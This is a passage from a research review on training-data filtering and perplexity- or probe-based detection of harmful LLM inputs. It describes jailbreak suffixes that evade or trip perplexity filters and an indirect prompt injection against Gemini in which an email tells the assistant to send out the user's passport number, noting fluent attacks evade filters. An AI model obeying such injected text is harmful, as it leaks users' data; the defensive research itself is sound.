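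The strict threshold generally led to better scores on tests of general ability, such as choosing a sensible ending for a passage, but Soldaini and colleagues chose the lenient one because they needed to keep enough text. They also tracked each model's perplexity on 4chan, Gab, the Manosphere and tweets in African American English, but they published those results only as curves in an appendix and did not use them to choose the filter. Their experiment is therefore more informative about the drawbacks of filtering than about detection. Together with Welbl and colleagues' results, it suggests that developers can remove much toxic text without making a model less capable, though not 78% of all documents.

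The toxicity and quality filters also removed largely different text. A corpus selected for well-formed prose may therefore still contain plenty of abuse, which is consistent with the earlier finding of hate speech on Wikipedia-like web pages.

### Comparing whole corpora

Besides removing abuse, developers who curate a corpus usually choose sources, delete badly formatted pages and discard text that does not look like prose. Magnusson and colleagues compared the combined effects of such choices by training six models with one billion parameters, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. Three of the corpora contained only web pages, and the other three added sources such as academic papers, books and code. All six models used the same tokenizer, and the researchers removed training documents that overlapped with the test text.

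For each test source, they ranked the six models by perplexity and correlated that ranking with the models' rankings on eight tests of ability. The eight correlations for 4chan are identical to those for the Manosphere and for Dolma's mixture of web pages, papers, books, code and Reddit posts. The three rankings are therefore almost certainly the same, which means the models that were worst at predicting hateful forums were also worst at predicting a broad mixture of ordinary text. With these six corpora, high perplexity on 4chan seems to be mainly a sign of narrow training text, and a model trained on narrow text will also give high perplexity to many harmless inputs.

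The largest increases that Magnusson and colleagues found were on harmless text. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of scientific papers, which contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas. Its perplexity was 14 on another collection that had many of the same kinds of papers but was processed differently. A model trained on RefinedWeb, another web-only corpus, had a perplexity of 21,652 on programs written in Max, a programming language for music.

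Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the filters used to clean the web pages completely removed some kinds of text. If so, complete exclusion can raise perplexity by a factor of thousands, far more than any toxicity filter raised it. But a detector based on the C4 model would rate mathematical formulas as much more suspicious than racist insults.

### Excluding a whole topic

All of these experiments concern offensive language. Removing it from training would probably have little effect on the perplexity of a polite request for dangerous help. A developer would have to remove text about the dangerous topic itself to make such requests surprising to the model.

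The clearest example is Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute released in 2025. As a safety measure, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. They reported that the model had high perplexity on those genomes. The method suits this category because its boundary is sharp. Databases record which viruses infect which hosts, so the developers could look up nearly all the relevant sequences, and experts would rarely disagree about what belongs. Harmful language is harder to separate out. A slur may appear in an attack, in a news report about the attack or in a joke between friends, so a developer needs a fallible classifier to decide which copies to remove. Even when the boundary is sharp, high perplexity shows only that an input belongs to the excluded category, so a detector would flag a vaccine researcher's sequence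 as readily as an attacker's.

### Harmless text that becomes more surprising

Researchers can also make toxic text more surprising by changing an already trained model. Suau and colleagues used 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless sentences to measure how well each neuron's activity separated the two groups, then reduced each neuron's output in proportion to how well it separated them. A neuron that did no better than chance kept its full output, one with an AUROC of 0.75 lost half, and a perfect one would have lost all of it. In Falcon-7B, this raised perplexity from 171 to 312 on toxic comments, but only from 9.0 to 9.5 on Wikipedia text.

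That looks like a better tradeoff than filtering, but it requires labelled examples of harm, which an anomaly detector is supposed not to need. Suau and colleagues also chose the neurons using sentences from the same dataset as the test comments. The only harmless text on which they measured perplexity was Wikipedia. Encyclopedia articles are so unlike toxic comments that testing on them would reveal little about false alarms on informal writing.

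Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured perplexity on harmless informal writing. They started with GPT-2 medium, which was already trained, and applied several methods for reducing toxic output. One method trained the model further on comments labelled as harmless. Another, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text. A third, GeDi, combines the model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller model that favours harmless text.

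Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on tweets. It rose substantially on toxic tweets, as intended, and less on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. But it rose disproportionately on harmless tweets that were in African American English or contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, perplexity increased by a factor of 2.1 on the harmless White-Aligned English tweets and 4.3 on the harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

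Stronger detoxification made the disparity worse. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity on tweets in African American English was about three times its perplexity on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English, close to the ratio Yang found with other models. The ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues gave GeDi's second model more weight. GeDi's default setting is even stronger, and it made perplexities so large that Xu and colleagues used a setting 100 times weaker for their main comparison.

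They trace the problem to the labels, since all the methods relied on comments that people had marked as toxic or harmless. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities because it targets them. A model or classifier trained on these labels therefore learns to treat the dialect and the identity words themselves as signs of toxicity.

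Some of the increase could have another cause, since the methods used data from comment sections and the tests used tweets. Xu and colleagues also didn't remove anything from GPT-2's original training text. Welbl and colleagues did filter their model's original training text, and they found the same pattern. Their unfiltered model already had a perplexity of 252 on tweets in African American English, compared with 118 on White-Aligned tweets, and filtering raised the loss more on the tweets in African American English. Filtering also left the model worse at predicting sentences about female actors than sentences about male actors, though the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well.

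The classifier's mistakes probably explain much of this. Welbl and colleagues had people rate text generated by their models. After strong detoxification, most passages that Perspective rated as very likely toxic were harmless according to the raters. Among passages from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

An operator could miss this kind of bias by checking only average perplexity. Welbl and colleagues demonstrate this with *output filtering*, in which a program discards generated text that a classifier scores as toxic. Suppose that the program keeps any given passage with a probability of at least ε. The probability of producing the passage then falls to no less than ε times its original value, so on a passage of n tokens the loss per token rises by at most

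−ln(ε) / n

If the program discarded 99% of passages about women and kept everything else, the perplexity of a 100-token passage about women would rise by less than 5%. So a small rise in perplexity does not show that a safety measure has treated a group fairly. For the same reason, a system can almost stop producing a kind of harmful text without that text becoming much more surprising.

Filtering can therefore widen the gap between toxic and ordinary text, but it also raises perplexity on harmless text, and more so for some kinds than others. With Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, the factor by which perplexity rose was about 2.1 times as large for toxic pages as for clean ones. With PPLM in Xu and colleagues' experiment, it was about 2.0 times as large for harmless tweets mentioning minorities as for other harmless tweets. This comparison is very rough because the two studies used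 different models, methods and kinds of text. But if one intervention had both effects, the detector would get better at separating abuse from standard English and hardly any better at separating it from harmless tweets about being gay or Muslim.

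## Does leaving harmful text out of training make it harder to recognise?

A racist joke and a few lines of an obscure programming language could have the same perplexity, so a detector that uses perplexity alone couldn't tell them apart. A classifier can tell them apart by using the model's *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. Developers often build guard models this way, by training a general language model further on labelled examples. But if the original training text contained little abuse, the activations may not separate abuse clearly from other unusual writing, and a classifier that relies on them could do worse.

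### Why a model may mix a rare concept with others

The activations at one point in a model form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with that many dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space. Toxic texts, for example, may tend to lie further along a certain direction than harmless ones. But a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some overlap, which researchers call *superposition*.

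Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured the overlap with a quantity they call *entanglement*:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the directions for toxicity and slang have a dot product of 0.8. Each unit that slang shifts a harmless message along the slang direction would then also shift it 0.8 units along the toxicity direction, so a detector that measures the toxicity direction might flag the message.

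Rare concepts are likely to have the worst overlaps. Training reduces a model's average prediction error, and an overlap causes errors mainly when one of the overlapping concepts appears in the text, so giving a separate direction to a concept that appears in one document in a million would hardly change the average.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on a tiny artificial model whose activations had four dimensions. Its training data came from three random processes, each producing sequences of four symbols, which gave the model 12 features to represent. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the average entanglement can't be lower than 0.43. The researchers varied how much data one process supplied and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When that process supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others, but as its share grew, their entanglement fell towards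 the average for the rest. This supports the explanation, but a model with 12 features can't show how large the effect would be in a real language model.

### What a probe measures

Researchers often train a probe to find out how well a real model represents a concept. The usual kind multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight, adds the results and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights, not the language model. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations must contain information about the concept in a form that a very simple classifier can use.

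However, a probe can succeed just by detecting which words a text contains, since activations record those too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) checked for this by comparing probes with a classifier that used only the text. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, the probes clearly beat the text classifier in all four model families. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, the probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. The activations therefore contain information about the user's request beyond the choice of words. This could help detect polite requests for dangerous help, which perplexity is likely to miss.

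The probes' thresholds did not transfer well between datasets, so a probe with good features can still filter poorly. Thresholds chosen to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were not.

### Adding abusive text to clean text

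Li and colleagues used probes to compare models trained on different amounts of abusive text. They trained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and added text from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models for each mixture.

They first gave each model four worked examples and asked it directly whether statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, were toxic. Many of ToxiGen's toxic statements are hateful without containing slurs, so a list of forbidden words would miss them. The models got steadily better at identifying toxic statements as the share of 4chan text in their training data increased.

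They then trained probes on the models whose training data contained 0% and 25% 4chan text. Each model had 384 *attention heads*, small components that gather information from earlier tokens, and each head got its own probe. They trained the probes on about 7,200 labelled ToxiGen statements and tested them on about 1,800 others. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 4chan text (p = 0.0002), with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18.

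Li and colleagues give no unit for this interval, but it must be percentage points, since two accuracies expressed as fractions can't differ by more than 1. So the average probe classified roughly 7 to 12 more statements correctly in every thousand. That is a small gain for a very large change in the training text. (The interval and the p-value also fit together poorly, because such a narrow interval would normally come with a much smaller p-value.)

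An average over all the heads may understate the benefit, since many heads probably have little to do with toxicity. Li and colleagues put more weight on the most accurate heads, which are the ones someone building a detector would use. Their histogram shows that the model trained with 4chan text had more heads with high probe accuracy, but they don't give a figure for the improvement among the best heads. Chance also affects which heads score highest, because testing on 1,800 statements gives each accuracy a standard error of about one percentage point, but this should affect both models about equally.

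The researchers also cared about the best heads because they wanted to make models less toxic by *steering*, which means shifting the activations of a few heads, here the 30 best, away from the toxicity direction while the model generates text. Without steering, a model trained with 10% 4chan text produced more toxic continuations of ToxiGen prompts than the model trained only on C4, with average toxicity scores of 49.5 and 41.4 out of 100. Weak steering reduced the first score to 16.3 but the second only to 36.3, and made both models slightly worse at general prediction, by the same amount.

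This difference is much larger than the one between the probes, and it is what a less entangled toxicity direction should produce. Steering along an entangled direction also disturbs other concepts, whereas a probe can partly compensate for overlap by adjusting its weights. The result does not show that a detector would improve by a similar amount. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan text and less well above that, but the probe comparison used only 0% and 25%, so the best mixture for a probe is unknown.

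Another weakness of the design is that adding 4chan text increased the total amount of training text from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, because Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 text fixed. Some of the improvement in the probes could come from the extra training, or from training on informal conversation of any kind. A model trained with the same amount of harmless forum text in place of the 4chan text would have been a useful control.

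### Filtering for toxicity and filtering for quality

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* had already reported a similar pattern by removing text rather than adding it. The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of C4, then gave each model the same further training on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. Any consistent difference in how well the models identify toxicity should therefore come from the original training text.

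They filtered the text for toxicity with Perspective and, separately, for quality with the classifier that measures similarity to Wikipedia and books. They also tried *inverse* filters, which removed the least toxic documents or those with the highest quality scores. The changes below are relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic text generated |
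|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 84% | +1.1% | +10.4% |
| Lowest quality, medium filter | 73% | +1.2% | +11.1% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +1.8% | +9.6% |
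| Highest quality (inverse) | 73% | −0.9% | +9.7% |

Filtering out toxic text made the models worse at identifying toxicity, and stricter filters made them worse still. Having less training text does not explain this, because the quality filter that kept 73% of the text raised identification by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 1.8%.

Among the toxicity filters, the inverse filter worked best. It discarded the least toxic documents, which raised the share of toxic text. The researchers recommend this kind of filter when the main goal is to identify toxicity, but the strict quality filter did about as well.

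The smaller differences may be noise. The study's two sets of results for models trained on unfiltered C4 have almost the same average but differ by up to 1.9 points on individual tests. On a test of offensive social media posts, the model trained with the inverse toxicity filter scored 2.0 points above one of these baselines and only 0.1 above the other. The 5.2% fall under the strictest toxicity filter is less likely to be noise.

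Most of that fall came from difficult examples. On the last round of DynaHate, a set of examples designed to fool classifiers, the score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen it dropped only from 91.1 to 90.2. Labelled examples may be enough to teach a filtered model to recognise more typical abuse, but not the disguised abuse that a determined attacker would send.

Filtering for quality and filtering out harm thus had opposite effects, though people call both "cleaning the data". A quality filter can leave well-written abuse in place, and the models trained after quality filtering generated more toxic text. A harm filter removes the examples from which a model could learn to recognise abuse.

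Filtering for quality also differs from choosing scientific sources. The quality classifier gives low scores to scientific papers and code, so a strict filter of this type would discard much of a scientific corpus. "Curated" models might therefore differ widely in how much scientific prose and how much abuse they were trained on.

The researchers also removed one source at a time from the Pile and repeated the tests.

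| Source removed from the Pile | Share of the Pile | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 26.9% | −1.9% |
| Web pages popular on Reddit | 6.9% | −1.5% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −0.2% |
| Other academic text | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2% |

Removing the academic sources made almost no difference, although they are much larger than the book collection. The models apparently learned very little about abuse from them that they did not also learn from the other sources. This is probably the most relevant evidence on what features a model would learn from an encyclopedia or a set of papers. It suggests that a model trained only on scientific text would be a poor base for an abuse classifier, though the researchers did not train one.

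Further training can supply some of what is missing. BERT, an older language model that many text classifiers build on, learned from Wikipedia (76%) and books (24%). Other researchers created HateBERT by training it further on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abusive content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits HateBERT along with other systems for detecting hateful and toxic text. A company could similarly train a copy of a curated model on abusive text, then build a guard model from that copy.

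Later training can also make a concept harder for a probe to detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used pairs of preferred and rejected replies to train models to write less toxic text. After this training, new toxicity probes had an AUROC of only 0.770 when a text classifier had chosen the preferred replies, compared with 0.926 when a probe had chosen them and 0.992 when ten probes had. These gaps are far larger than the average difference of about one percentage point that Li and colleagues found, although they measured accuracy, not AUROC. Safety training after the main training stage may affect a probe's performance more than the amount of abuse in the original text does.

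### Removing a subject

Abuse is partly a matter of style, and a model can learn a good deal about it from the mild examples a filter leaves in. But knowledge about a dangerous subject is often concentrated in fewer documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could remove such knowledge by filtering out biology text that might help someone develop a biological weapon.

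They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, and these made up about 8% of the main training text. The strict filter discarded all of them. A milder version also used a trained classifier in the final stage of training to keep harmless biology documents.

The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice questions about the targeted subject, but their unrelated abilities showed no measured decline. They still lacked much of the knowledge of that subject after the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

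This shows that filtering can remove specific knowledge, but a detector may not need that knowledge. Someone who can't pick a lock can still recognise a question about picking locks. The filtered models could use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so they could evidently process text about the subject. A probe could therefore probably detect that a request concerned dangerous biology, even if the model could not answer it.

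Finer distinctions would be harder to make. If a dangerous procedure differs from a safe one by only one compound, telling them apart requires information about what that compound does, and the filter may have removed every document that explained it. Filtering would then impair detection most for harmful technical text. O'Brien and colleagues did not test probes for harmful requests, so both predictions remain untested.

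Information about excluded material can also remain in a model even when the model's predictions do not reveal it. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that simple probes on a genome model could still read information about material its developers had left out of training.

The commercial model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, is a weaker test because Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks only late in training, to limit misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5%, and the earlier model Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore reduced the new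 model's improvement over K3 by only about a sixth.

Two things probably explain why so much of the skill remained. First, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so it started with whatever K3 already knew. Second, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, general coding material stayed in, and the cuts applied to the middle stage of training and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding programs, and a company can't remove that understanding from a coding model without ruining it. A model that can still carry out most of these attacks very likely has activations that would help a probe recognise requests for them, although Moonshot's test measured only the attacks.

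### Measuring both effects in the same models

A model trained without harmful text may give that text a higher perplexity but provide worse features for a classifier. This trade-off is plausible, but the evidence for each effect comes from different models. The two most comparable studies are Welbl and colleagues' experiment and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which both used Perspective to filter versions of C4 and trained models of about the same size. Removing roughly 15% of the documents raised the toxic-to-clean perplexity ratio from 1.4 to 2.3 in Welbl and colleagues' experiment, and lowered toxicity identification by 1.6% in *A Pretrainer's Guide*.

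On those figures, mild filtering looks worthwhile for a company that wants to use perplexity as a warning signal. But the 1.6% loss is what remained after every model had been trained further on thousands of labelled examples, and the loss might be larger for a probe, which can't change the model's activations. The company could also avoid the trade-off by using a curated model to measure perplexity and a model trained on broader text to classify inputs, though it would have to run both.

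A direct test would be to train models of the same size on the same number of tokens, varying only the share of harmful text. Researchers should replace the text they remove with harmless text from similar sources, so that training data without abuse still includes plenty of slang and short posts. Separate sets of models could test the effects of applying a quality filter and of removing a dangerous subject. Each model would need to be trained several times, because the differences found so far are often no larger than the variation between runs.

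The researchers would then score the same new inputs by perplexity and with a probe trained on a fixed set of labelled examples, and report the AUROC and FPR@95 of each method. The inputs should include nonsense strings, abuse, polite requests for dangerous help and harmful technical text. Each kind needs harmless examples in a similar style, including African American English and posts that mention minorities. The inputs should be labelled by people rather than by the classifier that filtered the training text. Testing the probes on kinds of harm missing from their labelled examples would show whether probes on a model with better features are also better at detecting new attacks.

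If filtering raised perplexity's AUROC and lowered the probe's, the trade-off would be real, and the results would show which kinds of harm it affects. Part of this work would need no new training, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. Other researchers could already use these to compare perplexity and probes on requests about the subject the filter removed.

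## Scoring an input by its probability

The studies of filtered training text mostly report perplexity averaged over thousands of pages, but a detector must score one input at a time. What it can detect depends heavily on whether it averages over the whole input, over short stretches, or not at all.

### The perplexity formula

For a text x made of T tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

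where the sum runs over all the tokens. A program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token in the text, averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. If every token has the same probability p, the result is 1/p. A perplexity of 20 therefore means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

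Suppose that a request consists of ten fluent tokens, each with a probability of 0.05 (all the numbers in this example are invented). Its perplexity is 20. Ten nonsense tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each have a perplexity of 10,000. One might expect the two strings joined together to score about 5,000, but they score only 447, because perplexity averages logarithms. If nonsense makes up a share s of the tokens, then

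PPL = 20^(1−s) × 10,000^s

If the same ten nonsense tokens follow ninety fluent ones, s is 0.1 and the perplexity is about 37. That is less than double the perplexity of the fluent text alone, so a threshold low enough to catch this prompt would also flag a lot of harmless text written in dialect.

A *windowed* filter avoids this dilution by computing perplexity for each short stretch of text and using the highest value. A ten-token window that covers the nonsense still gives 10,000, however much fluent text comes before it. Some filters use separate blocks instead of sliding the window one token at a time, so the nonsense may straddle two blocks. In the worst case, each block contains five nonsense tokens and scores 447, which is still far above 20.

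Windows also magnify the effect of harmless oddities on perplexity. Suppose an otherwise fluent prompt contains one part number to which the model gives a probability of one in a billion. That part number raises the perplexity from 20 to 24 over 100 tokens, but to 118 in a ten-token window. A long prompt also has more windows, so at least one is more likely to exceed the threshold.

Very short texts also tend to score high. One remedy is to score a message together with the text before it, as Otsu and colleagues did with computer logs. In a chat, the reply "Thursday" is improbable by itself but quite likely after a question about which day to book.

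### The filters of 2023

Researchers built the first perplexity filters for chat assistants in 2023, soon after the publication of an automated attack that adds nonsense tokens to a harmful request. Their results are now mostly of historical interest because they cover one attack and models that are long out of date, but they are still the clearest tests of the three ways of scoring.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) measured the perplexity of whole prompts with GPT-2. They generated about 1,400 attack prompts and collected about 175,000 regular ones from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading comprehension questions and requests for code. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that contained a real attack string were above 200.

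But some regular prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, particularly ones with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Alon and Kamfonas compared thresholds by their F2 score, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The best single threshold was about 1,000, with an F2 of 87.2%.

They then trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and prompt length in tokens. Length helps because the attack adds a long string to a complete request, whereas the regular prompts with extremely high perplexity were mostly very short. The F2 rose to 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, and the reported scores imply only about one false alarm among some 26,000 regular prompts. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of regular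 text.

The classifier raised impressively few false alarms, but it did so by learning from labelled attacks, so it is no longer strictly an anomaly detector. It learned to recognise one attack run with that attack's default settings. Alon and Kamfonas also acknowledge that their regular prompts, which came from existing datasets, may not reflect what people send to chat assistants.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared a whole-prompt filter with one that used ten-token windows. They scored prompts with five open chat models of about seven billion parameters and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench. Both filters stopped at least 99% of the prompts containing nonsense strings.

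Jain and colleagues chose a threshold at which neither filter could flag any of the harmful requests in AdvBench in their original wording. Yet the whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one 8.9%, because the model scored those instructions as less probable than any of the harmful requests. The rate also depended on the model, with the windowed filter flagging 2.5% under ChatGLM but 16% under Guanaco. They concluded that blocking about one harmless prompt in ten would be unacceptable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

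### Labelling each token

A windowed filter can show roughly where the strange text is, but its answer depends on the window size. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, labelled every token as ordinary (c_i = 0) or nonsense (c_i = 1). They chose the labels that maximise

Σ [(1 − c_i) log p_i + c_i log u] − λ × Σ |c_{i+1} − c_i|

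Here p_i is the language model's probability for token i, and u is the probability the token would have if someone had drawn it at random from all tokens made of basic keyboard characters. The first sum favours the nonsense label wherever random drawing explains a token better than the language model does. The second counts how often the label changes along the text, and each change costs λ. (The paper's first version of the formula has a plus sign before λ, but the algorithm treats the term as a cost.)

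For example, if there are 50,000 such tokens, u is 0.00002. A token to which the language model gives a probability of 0.0000001 is then 200 times more likely under random drawing, so labelling it nonsense gains log 200, or about 5.3. With λ at 20, one of the values that Hu and colleagues used, a single token this improbable in the middle of a prompt, such as a rare surname, keeps the ordinary label, because marking it would require two label changes, with a total penalty of 40. Eight in a row gain about 42, so they get the nonsense label. At the end of a prompt, four are enough because only one change is needed.

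A second version of the method gives each token a probability of being nonsense instead of a yes-or-no label. Both versions leave out the first token, which the filter often flagged simply because nothing came before it.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 prompts with nonsense strings and 107 without, and it classified all of them correctly. It was less accurate at locating the strings. The yes-or-no version marked 79% of the tokens that belonged to nonsense strings, and 63% of the tokens it marked were correct.

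The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The prompts without nonsense strings came from the same collection as the attack and were apparently the same kind of harmful request in plain English, yet the test counted letting them through as correct. The test also had no code, foreign languages or mathematics, the kinds of harmless text that caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas.

Hu and colleagues recommend the smallest GPT-2 model, which runs on an ordinary processor, because larger models did no better. That is plausible for recognising whole prompts, but their token-level figures are identical to four decimal places for all eight models they tried, including several versions of Llama 2, which splits text into tokens differently from GPT-2. Separate tests would almost never agree so exactly, so these figures are weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter.

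### Tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind later tested a perplexity filter on much more capable models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks in which a stranger emails the user instructions meant for the user's AI assistant. For example, the user might ask Gemini to summarise new emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the stranger. The filter scored only the email, since that was the part a stranger could control.

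The filter did well on unreadable strings. In tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected 75% of the emails containing them without flagging any harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it detected 68% with a false positive rate of 1%. It did best with windows of 20 tokens, detecting 81% with no false positives and 90.5% with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

The perplexity filter did poorly on instructions written in readable language. In a separate test on Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues set the filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless text, a rate they considered high. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In general, attacks written in fluent language escape perplexity filters.

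They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so there may be no threshold or window size that suits every subject. An assistant for programmers would need very different settings from one that answers questions about bus times. The filter adds little computation, though, because a model can compute these probabilities while it processes the text.

The Australian government's cybersecurity rules once named this method. In the March 2025 edition of its Information Security Manual, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2025) included a control, ISM-1924, that required applications to evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of prompts to detect adversarial suffixes. The Directorate removed the reference to perplexity that September. Its *September 2025 changes* (2025) describes the revision as extending the control to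 all generative AI applications and to unintended behaviour, but does not explain the removal. The current edition of *Guidelines for software development* (2026) still requires applications to evaluate prompts for "adversarial inputs or suffixes" but does not specify a method.

### Strange text with a high probability

All these filters treat low perplexity as a sign that a text is normal, but text can be highly predictable without resembling anything in the reference corpus. Some of Alon and Kamfonas's prompts ended in a row of twenty exclamation marks, a placeholder with no known effect on a model's safeguards. Normal users don't write like that, yet the repetition kept the perplexity of all these prompts below 18.

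The best-known example comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. The model assigned each image a *density*, the counterpart of probability for continuous quantities such as brightness. The researchers then gave the model photos of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

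The model assigned a higher density to the house numbers than to new photos of animals and vehicles, the kind it had trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues measured this in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The house numbers averaged 2.39, and the animals and vehicles averaged 3.46. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the typical house number had a density about 2^3300 times as high as the typical animal or vehicle photo. Two other kinds of model also assigned higher densities to the house numbers.

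The mistake went in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher probability to the animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this partly to how much the images vary. Photos of house numbers are simpler, with large areas of similar colour, and a model that has learned to predict complicated photos can predict simple ones even more easily. Similarly, a model trained on scientific papers may give a higher probability to a dull, repetitive advertisement than to a new scientific paper.

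### Typicality

The most probable outcome of a process may be abnormal. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about a hundred billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences with 70 heads and only one with all heads, so real tosses almost always give close to 70 heads. The sequences that a process normally produces are called its *typical set*, which in this case does not include the most probable sequence.

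Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that detectors should test whether an input belongs to the typical set, not whether it has a high density. Their test compares the likelihood of new inputs with the range of likelihoods that the model gives to normal data. It worked in several of the cases where high density had been misleading. For a single text, a simple test of this type flags x if

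|L(x) − L̄| > ε

where L(x) is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), L̄ is the average loss on the reference corpus and ε is the tolerance. If normal prompts have a perplexity of about 20 and ε is 1, the detector flags everything below about 7 or above about 54.

This would catch unusually predictable text, such as the same word repeated a hundred times. It would also flag some harmless text, including famous speeches and standard software licences, which a model may have seen so often in training that it has nearly memorized them. It would still flag a prompt in a dialect with a perplexity of 60, three times the normal level, and it would miss a polite request for dangerous help, because a perplexity of about 20 is typical.

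### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Polite requests are hard to catch because perplexity depends much more on how a text is written than on what it means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Reversing the meaning raised the perplexity by a factor of 1.7, while a typo that preserved the meaning raised it by a factor of 7.6.

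This fits Arora, Huang and He's finding that perplexity detects background shifts (such as changes of style) far better than semantic shifts (changes of meaning). Compared with an encyclopedia, a nonsense string is an extreme change of style, and crude abuse usually changes both style and meaning. But a polite question about making a poison may differ from a polite question about treating poisoning only in its meaning, so perplexity should separate the two poorly. Training on curated text would not fix that, because both questions are equally close to an encyclopedia's style.

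### What Bayes' rule requires

A detector should ideally rank inputs by how likely they are to be harmful. Bayes' rule expresses that in terms of two probabilities of the text. In odds form, it is

P(harmful | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | safe)] × [P(harmful) / P(safe)]

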